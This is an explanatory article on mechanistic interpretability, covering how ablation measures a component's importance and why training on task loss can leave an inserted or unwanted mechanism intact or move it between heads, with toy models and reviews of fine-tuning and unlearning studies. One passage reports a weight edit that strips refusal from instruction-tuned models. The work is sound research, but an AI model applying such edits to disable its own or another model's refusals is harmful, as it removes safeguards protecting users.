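# Why training on task loss can leave a circuit intervention without effect, and how ablation can move a mechanism to another component

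## Attention heads, ablation and what it means for a component to matter

A circuit intervention is a deliberate change to the inside of a neural network that aims to remove, install or repair one mechanism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks produce their outputs, use these interventions to test their explanations, and hope eventually to use them to correct faults in language models. Interventions nearly always involve training, because a network that has lost or gained a part usually needs further training before it works well again. This training aims to reduce the task loss, a number that is calculated from the network's outputs and has no term for its internal workings. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Its loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that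 actually came next.

Measuring what each component contributes is the only way to tell whether such training changes the one the researcher had in mind.

### The residual stream, heads and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. They add their outputs to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum, which for a model of two layers comes to

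h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, Attn₁ is the combined output of all the heads in the first layer, and so on. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Another matrix turns the final vector into a score called a logit for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through its own matrices, and whatever a component writes stays there unless a later component cancels it. A head adds information from elsewhere in the text. One pair of matrices in the head determines how much each position attends to each earlier position. Another pair determines what the head copies from there and how it writes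 the copy into the stream. Heads in the same layer do not depend on each other, and their outputs add up. So if two heads in a layer would write the same vector at the same position, later layers receive the same sum whichever head writes it.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. More formally, it is a subgraph of the whole model, where the nodes are heads and MLPs and the edges are the flow of information between them. Circuits found in practice are approximations, and according to Barez and colleagues they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

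The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. In a text containing A B ... A, it finds the earlier A and predicts B. Take "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat". The work needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came just before.
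2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with those records. The match is at "sat", so the head attends there and copies "sat" towards the output, which raises its logit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and make that token more likely to be predicted next. In the standard architecture, single-layer models never form such heads, because a head can take account of the token before the position it attends to only if an earlier head has already copied that information to that position.

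In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported testing this description by replacing a two-layer model's learned attention patterns with idealised ones. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference produced by ablating the previous-token head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65 per cent, rising to about 75 per cent when the rule also covered matches on two tokens in a row. The rule therefore describes most of what the induction head does, but not all of it. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, of a different route to the same behaviour, in which an earlier head fetches the position of the previous A and the induction head then attends one position later.

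Another much-studied case is the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. At the end of the circuit, "name-mover heads" attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output.

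### Ablation and the measurement of importance

To find out whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they switch it off and see how the network's behavior changes. The rest of the network still needs a vector from the head as input, so they have to replace the head's output with something else, and there are three common choices.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over some set of inputs.
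- Resample ablation puts in the output the head produced on another input, picked at random.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest form of ablation, but zero is a rather arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which keeps the background and removes only what varies between inputs. In a name-mover head, for example, it keeps the information that the output is a name but removes which name it is. The choice of inputs to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one of the names occurs twice.

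When the replacement values come from another input, researchers can choose that input to test for something specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Values from a run on "The Louvre is in" test which components deal with the landmark, and values from the same prompt in Italian test which ones register the language. What an ablation tests therefore always depends on how it is done, and two researchers who ablate the same head in different ways can disagree about its importance without either being wrong.

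The importance of a component A is the difference between two losses:

importance of A = loss with A ablated − loss without ablation

Ablation changes only the component's output and leaves all the weights as they are. Suppose a model reads A B ... A and gives B a probability of 0.80 as the next token. Its loss on that token is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. Ablating the induction head lowers the probability to 0.50 and raises the loss to 0.69, so the head's importance on this token is 0.47. If ablating another head lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.79, that head's importance is about 0.01. In practice, researchers average importance over many inputs. One variant, used by Li and Janson (2024) in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, scores the ablated model against the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answer.

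A component's measured importance depends on what replaces its output during ablation. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the indirect-object task, it did a ninth as much damage as zero ablation and a third as much as mean ablation for the median component. Importance can also be negative. Two heads in GPT-2 small reduce the model's preference for the correct name, and the model favours that name more strongly when their contribution is removed.

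If removing or altering a component leaves a behaviour unchanged, that component is causally irrelevant to the behaviour as long as the rest of the network is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda compare some pairs of heads to an OR gate, which is on if either of its inputs is on. Ablating either head alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the behaviour. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore suggest that both are irrelevant. Only joint ablation, which switches off several components at once, shows that the model needs one of the two.

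### Direct and total effect

An ablated head can change the output along two kinds of route. Its own contribution to the final sum disappears, and the later components that used to read that contribution now compute something else. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let Y be the logit of the correct token. Then

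total effect = Y (head replaced, everything later recomputed) − Y (intact)

direct effect = Y (head replaced, everything else held at its intact value) − Y (intact)

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect on the logits, including its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head.

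Suppose an induction head adds 3 to the logit of B, and a later component that reads its output adds another 1. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the direct effect of ablation is −3 and the total effect is −4. The previous-token head's output at the first B has no direct effect on the prediction at the second A, because only attention heads can move information between positions. The total effect of ablating that output may still be as large as the induction head's, because the induction head has nothing to match without it. A researcher who measured only direct effects would therefore miss the previous-token head.

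The total effect is often smaller in magnitude than the direct effect, because later components sometimes compensate for part of what the ablation removed within the same forward pass (a single run of the model on a single input). This is called self-repair. If another head in the example responded to the ablation by adding 2 to the logit of B, the total effect would shrink from −4 to −2 while the direct effect stayed at −3.

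### Ablating, retraining and training without a part

Every experiment so far has used a trained model and left its weights unchanged. The researcher changed some values during a run, read the output, and could then have restored the original model. Much confusion comes from comparing these results with those of experiments that do change the weights. There are two distinct kinds of such experiments.

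Ablating a component of a finished model shows what the existing weights can do without it. Olsson and colleagues used this kind of ablation in their study of 34 transformers. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all on the smaller models and some on snapshots saved partway through training, but they did not train any model with a head missing. In their small models without MLPs, almost all of the improvement in prediction from having more context depended on induction heads.

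Training a network from scratch with a component missing shows what the network can learn without it. The weights start out random, so there is no existing mechanism to move or repair.

When training continues after a component is removed, the network already has its other mechanisms, including those that used to work with that component. Training can strengthen a partly formed mechanism, build a new one, or adapt the later layers to work without the missing component. If the component is only switched off, its output no longer affects the loss, so its weights receive no gradient from the loss. Those weights stay roughly as they were, though some training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, and the old mechanism may still be intact when the component is switched back on.

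Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did the first two of these on the same small network, which had two layers of attention heads, with eight heads in the second layer, and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the two classes, and the network had to give the label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. The network had to find the matching character in the context, which is what induction heads do. It reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and several second-layer heads became induction heads, of which Head 3 was the strongest.

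Ablating Head 3 in the finished network lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and ablating any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. With the other seven off, Head 3 still reached 98 per cent. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks from the same random starting weights, each with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task by itself, though more slowly than the full set. Ablating one of the weaker heads in the finished network would therefore have suggested that it was useless, even though it could learn the whole task when trained alone.

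Leaving out parts of a model does harm when the remaining parts can't express the computation. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer models, which can be seen as two-layer models trained without their second layer. These never formed induction heads, however long they were trained. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that heads match against, could include the previous token's key, one-layer models gained the missing ability to learn from context.

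Neither the knock-out nor the run from scratch by Singh and colleagues shows what would happen if one removed Head 3 from the finished network and continued training. The other heads would start with their partial induction behaviour rather than random weights, and because accuracy would be only about 1 per cent lower, the task loss would leave little to correct. The remaining heads might grow a little stronger, but this is a guess.

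### Two puzzles

Suppose a researcher sets a head's weights by hand so that it attends to the previous token, then trains the whole model on its task. The loss falls to its usual level, but ablating the head doesn't change it. The model performs the task with other parts, so the installed mechanism is causally irrelevant. Removing a mechanism can fail in a similar way. A researcher may train the model until an unwanted behaviour disappears from its outputs, then find that the old mechanism still runs and that a later component cancels its result. In both cases, training succeeds as measured by the task loss, but the intervention doesn't change the model's mechanism as intended.

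The other puzzle is that ablating a working mechanism can seem to move it to another component. The researcher switches off the main induction head and continues training. Predictions on repeated text get worse at first, then recover, and by the end a different head attends to the earlier B and copies it. Training may have built the mechanism in the second head, in which case it has relocated. Or the second head may have been able to do the job from the start and only needed the first one switched off, in which case it was a backup and nothing has moved. The final loss can be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what the second head could do before the continued training began.

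## The case that task loss does not care where a computation happens

Both puzzles may have the same explanation. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs have the same task loss, even if the computation runs through different heads. Training follows the slope of the loss, and there may be no slope between two such settings. A researcher who expects ordinary training to bring a particular head into use is therefore relying on information that the training signal doesn't contain.

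### Why the loss constrains only a sum

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the general form of the argument. It defines a functional symmetry as an invertible change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. The loss depends on the weights only through those outputs, so a functional symmetry leaves the loss the same too. If the change can be made gradually, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to it at every point, so gradient descent never pushes the weights along that direction.

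Attention heads allow such changes because their outputs add up. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, work this out for a small model with one attention layer, three heads and three input features. Each head has access to every feature. Head h passes on feature j with a strength c_hj, which combines four trained numbers, and the prediction depends only on the totals:

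w_j = c_1j + c_2j + c_3j

The training objective "constrains only the sums", as they put it. Suppose the best total for some feature is 0.5. Head 1 could supply all of it, or heads 1, 2 and 3 could supply 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss would be the same, but ablating head 1 would remove the whole feature from the first network and only 40 per cent of it from the second.

These networks all have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the update rule. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if their model starts from small random weights of scale α, each feature ends up almost entirely in a single head, while the other heads' shares stay on the order of α⁴. The random starting weights determine which head that is, and every head is equally likely.

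As a result, a head's importance under ablation can differ between two training runs that both reach the optimum of the same objective. In their set-up, task B needs a feature that task A should ignore, and training gives that feature half the strength that would be best for task B. With probability 4/9, the head that carries this feature carries neither of the features that the two tasks use without conflict. Ablating it then brings task A's error to zero and quadruples task B's. With other random starts, the head also carries at least one of those features, and the same ablation removes that as well.

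### A toy model with two paths

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with only two paths, invented for illustration. The output is w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the strength of an old path and w₂ the strength of a new one. The target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)².

Each path is a product of two equal weights, w_i = u_i². This product is analogous to the pair of matrices that a real attention head uses to copy information. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

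Each weight in path i changes at the rate u_i(1 − w₁ − w₂). The strength of the path therefore changes as

dw_i/dt = 2 w_i (1 − w₁ − w₂)

Dividing by w_i gives the proportional growth rate, 2(1 − w₁ − w₂). This rate is the same for both paths whatever their sizes, so the ratio w₁/w₂ never changes.

With u₁ on one axis and u₂ on the other, the output u₁² + u₂² is the squared distance from the origin, so the settings that solve the task form a circle of radius 1. The loss depends only on that distance, so its gradient points directly towards or away from the origin. Training therefore moves the weights along a ray from the origin until they reach the circle. The starting weights fix the angle of that ray, which determines how much of the output each path produces.

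The fixed ratio is a stronger but less general property than the tie in the loss. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a symmetry always makes the loss flat in some direction, but need not come with a quantity that training conserves. In their example, a linear network with two layers of 2 × 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries of this kind but only three independent conserved quantities. The loss is flat in some direction for any network whose components can stand in for one another, while the fixed ratio depends on details, several of which come up again below.

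### Installing a mechanism

Suppose the old path starts at w₁ = 0.1 and a researcher inserts a new one at w₂ = 0.001. The ratio stays at 100 to 1 throughout training, which stops when the sum reaches 1, with w₁ = 0.990 and w₂ = 0.010. The new path then has almost no causal effect, since ablating it lowers the output only from 1 to 0.99, whereas ablating the old path lowers it to 0.01. The researcher might still conclude that the insertion worked, because the loss is zero and both paths have grown by a factor of almost ten.

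More often, the researcher edits a model that has already learned the task, so the old path is at 1 and the error is zero. An inserted path that doesn't change the output gets no gradient, however long training continues. If the inserted path is strong enough to change the output, training shrinks both paths in proportion until the excess is gone. For example, inserting a path of strength 0.5 beside an old path of strength 1 brings the sum to 1.5, and training then shrinks the old path to 0.67 and the new one to 0.33. The new path now supplies a third of the output, but only because the researcher made it strong enough that it still had this share after training weakened it.

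Healing, the further training that restores a model's performance after an edit, can rebuild the old path even when the researcher meant it to bring a new one into use. Suppose the researcher weakens the old path from 0.99 to 0.5 to make room for a new path at 0.01. The output drops to 0.51, which leaves an error for training to correct. Both paths again grow in proportion to their strength, and they end at 0.98 and 0.02. For the new path to contribute most of the output, the researcher would have to cut the old one below 0.01 before healing begins.

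Larger linear networks behave similarly. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied parallel paths whose outputs must add up to a target matrix. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, used the same kind of network with two four-layer paths and froze the weights of path B for 150 epochs (passes through the training data).

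When path B's updates were paused at the very start of training, path A learned every feature of the task, and path B did not catch up once its updates resumed. A pause from epoch 400 affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. A pause from epoch 750 had a negligible effect, and the paths ended with equal shares. Path B's output counted towards the prediction throughout, so the pause was not an ablation. After the earliest pause, path B was in a similar position to an inserted mechanism, which joins a network whose other parts have left no error for it to reduce.

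### Removing a mechanism

Now let a single path of strength w = 0.99 produce an unwanted behaviour. The researcher changes the target to 0 and trains again. If the path were the only thing that could change, the loss would drive it towards zero. But a real network has other parts that can change the output, so the toy model gets a freely trained correction b, a single weight that starts at 0 and adds to the output. The loss is ½(w + b)², and the two move as

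dw/dt = −2w(w + b)

db/dt = −(w + b)

Dividing one equation by the other gives dw/db = 2w, so w = 0.99 e^(2b) throughout training. Training stops when w + b = 0, which happens on this curve only near w = 0.42, b = −0.42.

The output is now exactly right, so no test of the outputs could detect a problem. But about 43 per cent of the old path remains, and the correction cancels it. If a later edit removes b, or if b fails to respond on some unfamiliar input, the unwanted output returns at 0.42.

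The correction provides part of the error reduction because the loss rewards any change that reduces the error, wherever it happens. The size of that part depends on how fast b learns. The old path survives at 0.84 if b learns ten times as fast, but falls to 0.11 if b learns ten times as slowly. Both solutions are equally good under the loss. Finding where fine-tuned language models fall in this range requires experiments on those models because the toy model cannot show it.

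### Switching a path off during training

Ablation pressure changes the loss itself. Suppose the task is solved with w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.01, and the researcher now trains with path 1 switched off on a random fraction p of the steps. The average loss becomes

(1 − p) · ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + p · ½(1 − w₂)²

Ordinary training required only that w₁ + w₂ = 1, which every point on a line satisfies. Now the output must also be right when only w₂ is present. For any p between 0 and 1, the only solution that meets both conditions is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the function moves completely to path 2. This is relocation in the full sense, because path 2 could supply only a hundredth of the output beforehand and weight updates added the rest.

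At p = 0.1, path 2 starts growing at a tenth of the speed it would have at p = 1, because only one step in ten exposes the error. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes path 2 about 2.3 time units at p = 1 and roughly 28 at p = 0.1. The slowdown is somewhat more than tenfold because path 1 is still active on the other nine-tenths of steps, and those steps shrink both paths a little whenever the growth of path 2 pushes the full output above 1.

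The old path then disappears very slowly. Only its remaining strength keeps the output slightly too high on the unablated steps, so the gradient reducing it weakens as it shrinks. At p = 0.1, its strength takes about 500 time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the loss looked flat would probably find some of the old mechanism still in place.

Permanent ablation, p = 1, is quicker but leaves the old path intact. Path 1 gets no gradient and stays at 0.99 while path 2 grows to 1. Switching path 1 back on gives an output of 1.99. If ordinary training then resumes, both paths shrink in proportion and end very close to 0.5 each, so the mechanism that seemed to have moved is now in both places. Ablating a head on every step can therefore show that another head is able to learn the job, but the original head can still do it too.

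The result changes again if the ablation has no particular target and each path is off independently with probability 0.1. The output should now be 1 whether both paths are on, only the old one or only the new one, but no pair of strengths makes this true in all three cases. The best compromise gives both paths the strength 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and training ends there from any start in which both paths are present, including 0.99 and 0.01. This duplicates the computation instead of moving it, because the old path keeps the computation and the new one gains it too. The copies are only about half strength in this linear model, so neither is a full backup for the other. With an ablation probability of 0.5, each would rise to 0.67.

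A theorem about dropout, which switches off random units during training, generalises this case. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) studied linear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that dropout has the same effect on average as adding a penalty to the loss. For each hidden unit, the penalty multiplies the squared size of the incoming weights by the squared size of the outgoing weights, then sums over units. In the toy model, the penalty is a multiple of w₁² + w₂², which for a given w₁ + w₂ is smallest when the two weights are equal. They proved that at every global optimum, this product is the same for all hidden units. Dropout therefore favours spreading the computation evenly across locations that task loss alone does not distinguish. Only ablation aimed at a particular component favours moving the computation away from it.

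Singh and colleagues point out that their network formed several induction heads without any dropout, so finding the same mechanism in several heads is not a sign that a network was trained under such pressure.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, which amounts to penalizing their squared size. It might seem to remove redundant paths. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows its effect when weight matrices are multiplied together, as they are in attention. Penalizing the squared sizes of two such matrices becomes equivalent during training to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values (the strengths of the separate directions in which the matrix acts). In a simple linear network, decay of strength λ lowers each singular value by λ and eliminates any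 that were below λ.

In the toy model, the corresponding penalty is λ(w₁ + w₂). It depends only on the sum, so every split of the same total between the two paths still has the same loss. With λ = 0.1, training from 0.1 and 0.001 ends at 0.891 and 0.009, in the same ratio of 100 to 1. Decay eliminates a direction that contributes little to the task, but not the weaker of two paths that contribute to the same direction.

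Cancellation is different because an old path at 0.42 and a correction at −0.42 both add to the weight-decay penalty while having no combined effect. Decay therefore gradually shrinks both, and the old mechanism eventually disappears. Kobayashi and colleagues list a decay strength of 0.1 for GPT-3 and LLaMA. With a learning rate of 0.00001, for example, a weight under that decay loses a millionth of its value per step and needs nearly 700,000 steps to halve, so a short fine-tuning run would leave the hidden mechanism almost unchanged.

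### Learning speed and the update rule

The fixed ratio is much more fragile than the tie. Each row of this table changes one thing about the toy model, with the old path starting at 0.1 and the new one at 0.001.

| Change | Old path ends at | New path ends at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| One weight per path | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Three weights per path | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| New path learns three times as fast | 0.68 | 0.32 |
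| Each step uses only the sign of the gradient | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A path with a single weight grows by the same amount as its competitor, whatever their sizes, so the insert catches up. With two weights, growth is proportional to size. With three or more, the larger path also grows faster in proportion to its size, so it pulls further ahead. Shi and colleagues found this effect of depth in simulations. With two layers of weights, the task's features divided more or less evenly between two paths, and by seven layers each of the strongest features had concentrated in one path or the other. The path that got a given feature varied with the random initialization. They saw the same trend after adding the nonlinear functions ReLU and Tanh. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) also reports that an imbalance in the starting weights can leave one path explaining all the data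 while the other stays inactive.

A new path can overcome a poor start by learning faster. In the fourth row, it learns five times as fast and ends up doing about 64 per cent of the work. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes learning in a class of linear networks as a race between paths, in which the paths that share the most structure learn fastest and come to dominate. Singh and colleagues suggest that induction heads may race in a similar way. Head 3, the strongest in their full network, was also the quickest to learn when it was the only active head in its layer. The other heads followed this pattern only loosely. Head 1, for example, became the second strongest in the full network but was the third slowest to learn alone. Heads that learn together evidently affect one another's speed, whereas the toy model's two paths do so only through their shared error.

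The last row of the table matters most for language models, which people usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) catalogue the quantities that gradient flow conserves in transformers and other networks, and show that gradient descent in small steps approximately conserves them. They also examine a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, and found no conserved quantities for two-layer linear networks and attention layers outside the scalar case. The toy model is scalar, and in it sign-only steps preserve the difference u₁ − u₂ instead of the ratio, so the new path ends with 30 per cent of the work instead of 1 per cent.

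Large steps can also change how paths divide the computation. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from the fact that gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that curves too sharply for its step size. For paths of depth L and strengths σ, the curvature at a solution is L times the sum of σ^(2 − 2/L). If L is greater than 2, the curvature is lowest when the paths have equal strength. At depth 20, an even split between two paths has little more than half the curvature of a single dominant path. In the paper's simulations with large steps, one path first took over, then the output began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved strength back to the other path. The same happened in a small three-layer Tanh network. At depth 2, the curvature is twice the sum of the strengths, so every split has the same curvature and large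 steps no longer favour an equal one. The paper leaves multi-head attention to future work.

These results considerably weaken one version of the argument, which is that a small inserted mechanism always stays small while the network is still learning the task. Under Adam, it might well take on a substantial share of the computation. But none of the changes in the table helps a mechanism inserted after the task is solved, because faster learning and sign-only steps both need an error to act on. And when the update rule does favour a location, it does so because of curvature, speed or starting size, which are unrelated to the researcher's reasons for choosing a head.

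### Limited capacity and tasks that only one component can do

The argument so far assumes that either path could do the whole computation. Suppose instead that the old path can't exceed 0.6, perhaps because the head has too few dimensions for everything it must write. With starting values of 0.1 and 0.001, the old path grows to 0.6 and stops. Only the new path can reduce the remaining error of about 0.4, so it grows until it makes up the difference. Ablating it would then raise the loss substantially. The loss still depends only on the outputs, but the outputs can't be right without the new path. Researchers can deliberately make a component necessary in this way, for example by adding a penalty that only that component can lower.

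The same limit makes relocation incomplete. If the new path is the one that can't exceed 0.6, switching off the old path on some steps raises the new path to 0.6 and leaves the old path with the remaining 0.4.

In an experiment close to this, Kleinman and colleagues again withheld updates from path B for the first 200 epochs, but also permanently disabled one feature in path A. Path A learned all the other features, and once path B's updates began, it learned only the disabled one. The experiment reproduces a finding from the 1970s on animals raised with one eye covered. When the open eye had a small lesion, the covered eye later came to serve only the region the lesion left blank.

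In a transformer, the order of the layers restricts where a computation can happen, even when every head has spare capacity. Induction heads, for instance, depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in the first layer of their network, and any one of them was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The loss leaves the choice of head within that layer largely open, but not the choice of layer. A previous-token head installed in the second and last layer could not support induction, because no later head could read its output.

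## Experiments in which task training leaves the targeted mechanism unused or intact

In the toy model, an unwanted path can survive training because a correction elsewhere cancels its output. In experiments on transformers, old mechanisms have survived in much the same way, though how much survives varies with the learning rate and the training data. In most of these experiments, researchers tried to remove or overwrite a mechanism rather than install one.

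### Old capabilities under fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to a capability when fine-tuning makes it disappear from a model's outputs. Fine-tuning might delete the capability, or it might leave it in place and add a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar to know exactly what the models could do before fine-tuning. Among other tasks, the models learned to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could answer correctly every time by still counting *a* and adding one.

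Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining took this shortcut. They did well on test strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it. Their accuracy at counting *a* dropped quickly, so a test of the outputs would have suggested that they had lost this capability.

But Jain and colleagues restored the counting of *a* by removing 5 to 15 neurons, which they found by searching for those whose removal most improved it. Accuracy on *b* fell. Deleting a few neurons can't build a counting mechanism, so most of the old one must have survived. The deleted neurons had roughly the same role as the correction in the toy model.

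They also trained linear probes, simple predictors fitted to a model's activations. When the shortcut was available, probes could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned models. They then trained the models to count *a* again. After fine-tuning with the shortcut, this took about 3,000 iterations. A comparison model pretrained to count *b* took 4,500 and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. This difference is fairly modest, and the pruning result is stronger evidence. Models that had seen more *b*s in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 iterations.

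Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old computation. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth and at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, and the wrapper was clearest at the lower rate. At the higher rate, probes recovered less of the old count in models that had rarely seen *b*. In a second set of transformers, compiled from a hand-written program, attention stayed on *a* after fine-tuning unless the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was absent. The old computation therefore changed when a simple correction couldn't solve the new task and the updates were large enough for the model to learn another solution.

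Learning to count *b* also never required a model to lose the ability to count *a*, so these experiments are better evidence that a mechanism persists when it is unused than when training works against it.

Jain and colleagues came closer to deliberate removal when they pretrained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12 per cent, the same as for a control model pretrained without twists. They then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 iterations, the models pretrained with twists wrote them in 56 or 44 per cent of stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31 per cent for the control.

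Nearly all the percentages reported for this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44 and 31 per cent is two stories. The loss curves are more convincing, because the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the controls never reached.

### Edited weights and planted facts

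Work on larger models has mostly confirmed that old computations outlast fine-tuning. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found across thirteen pairs of models that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its earlier behaviour when one of its middle layers receives the activations of the model it was fine-tuned from. The later layers can evidently still process the old activations. As Sharma and Trivedi point out, this doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the model, because the change may lie in the earlier layers or the later layers may be unable to overcome the old input.

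The most direct way to test task training is to edit a model's weights, train it further, and then check the behaviour and the edit separately. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* with five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they removed the models' refusal of harmful requests. They found a direction *d* in the residual stream that accompanies refusal, then changed the matrices that write to the stream to reduce or eliminate their output along *d*.

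The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 per cent. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 1,024 steps on general-purpose data, in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate climbed back to 61 per cent. To see whether the edit had come undone, they measured how strongly each matrix W now wrote along *d*:

restored share = (‖dᵀW after training‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖) / (‖dᵀW original‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖)

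A share of 1 would mean that the matrices wrote along *d* as strongly as before the edit. The share averaged 0.004 across all runs and never exceeded 0.0079, so the edit stayed almost intact even though the behaviour had largely returned. The small amount that training added along *d* had little in common with the original weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071.

Training may have sent the refusal signal through circuits the edit hadn't changed, or built a new route for it. It may also have made a few small changes along *d* with large effects, since the formula gives equal weight to inputs the model often uses and inputs it never uses. Telling these possibilities apart requires ablating components after training. Because the edit covered matrices throughout the network, it doesn't show what would happen if only one head were edited.

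How much of the behaviour returned depended on what the training data opposed. Reinforcement learning with a reward model, on different data, left the refusal rate at 7 per cent. Glass and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the training method. In a separate experiment, closer to installing a behaviour, they strengthened a direction associated with short answers, which cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Fine-tuning on data with few examples against brevity left the average at 69, but the effect varied by model. The three Llama models kept their answers as short as before or made them shorter, Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect, and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it.

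In all these studies, researchers had to infer where the original mechanism was. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead chose the location themselves. They divided invented people into six groups and taught language models personal details about them. Training examples for each group could update only a particular 5 per cent of the eligible weights, picked at random. The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods, which train a model to stop giving out certain information, to three of the groups.

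Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well the size or direction of a weight's change predicted whether that weight stored the targeted facts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the method that forgot best, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A reference method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915, although SimNPO had nearly matched it at forgetting, judged by the outputs. They did not find SimNPO's low score surprising, since "there are many ways to optimize the respective unlearning objective function".

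After later fine-tuning on other people's details, models treated with the reference method leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. For numeric details, though, SimNPO held up equally well, so missing the original weights did not always leave the information easy to recover. Normal training is not known to scatter each group's facts over random individual weights, so the exact scores may not carry over to facts a model has learned that way.

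Jain and colleagues found that old information often survives training on outputs, but LACUNA shows that even a simple training objective can erase much of it when the updates go to the right weights.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers rarely know in advance where a model stores a fact, as they do in LACUNA, so they usually locate the fact first and then edit the model there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it. Their experiments concern overwriting, which means replacing one fact with another.

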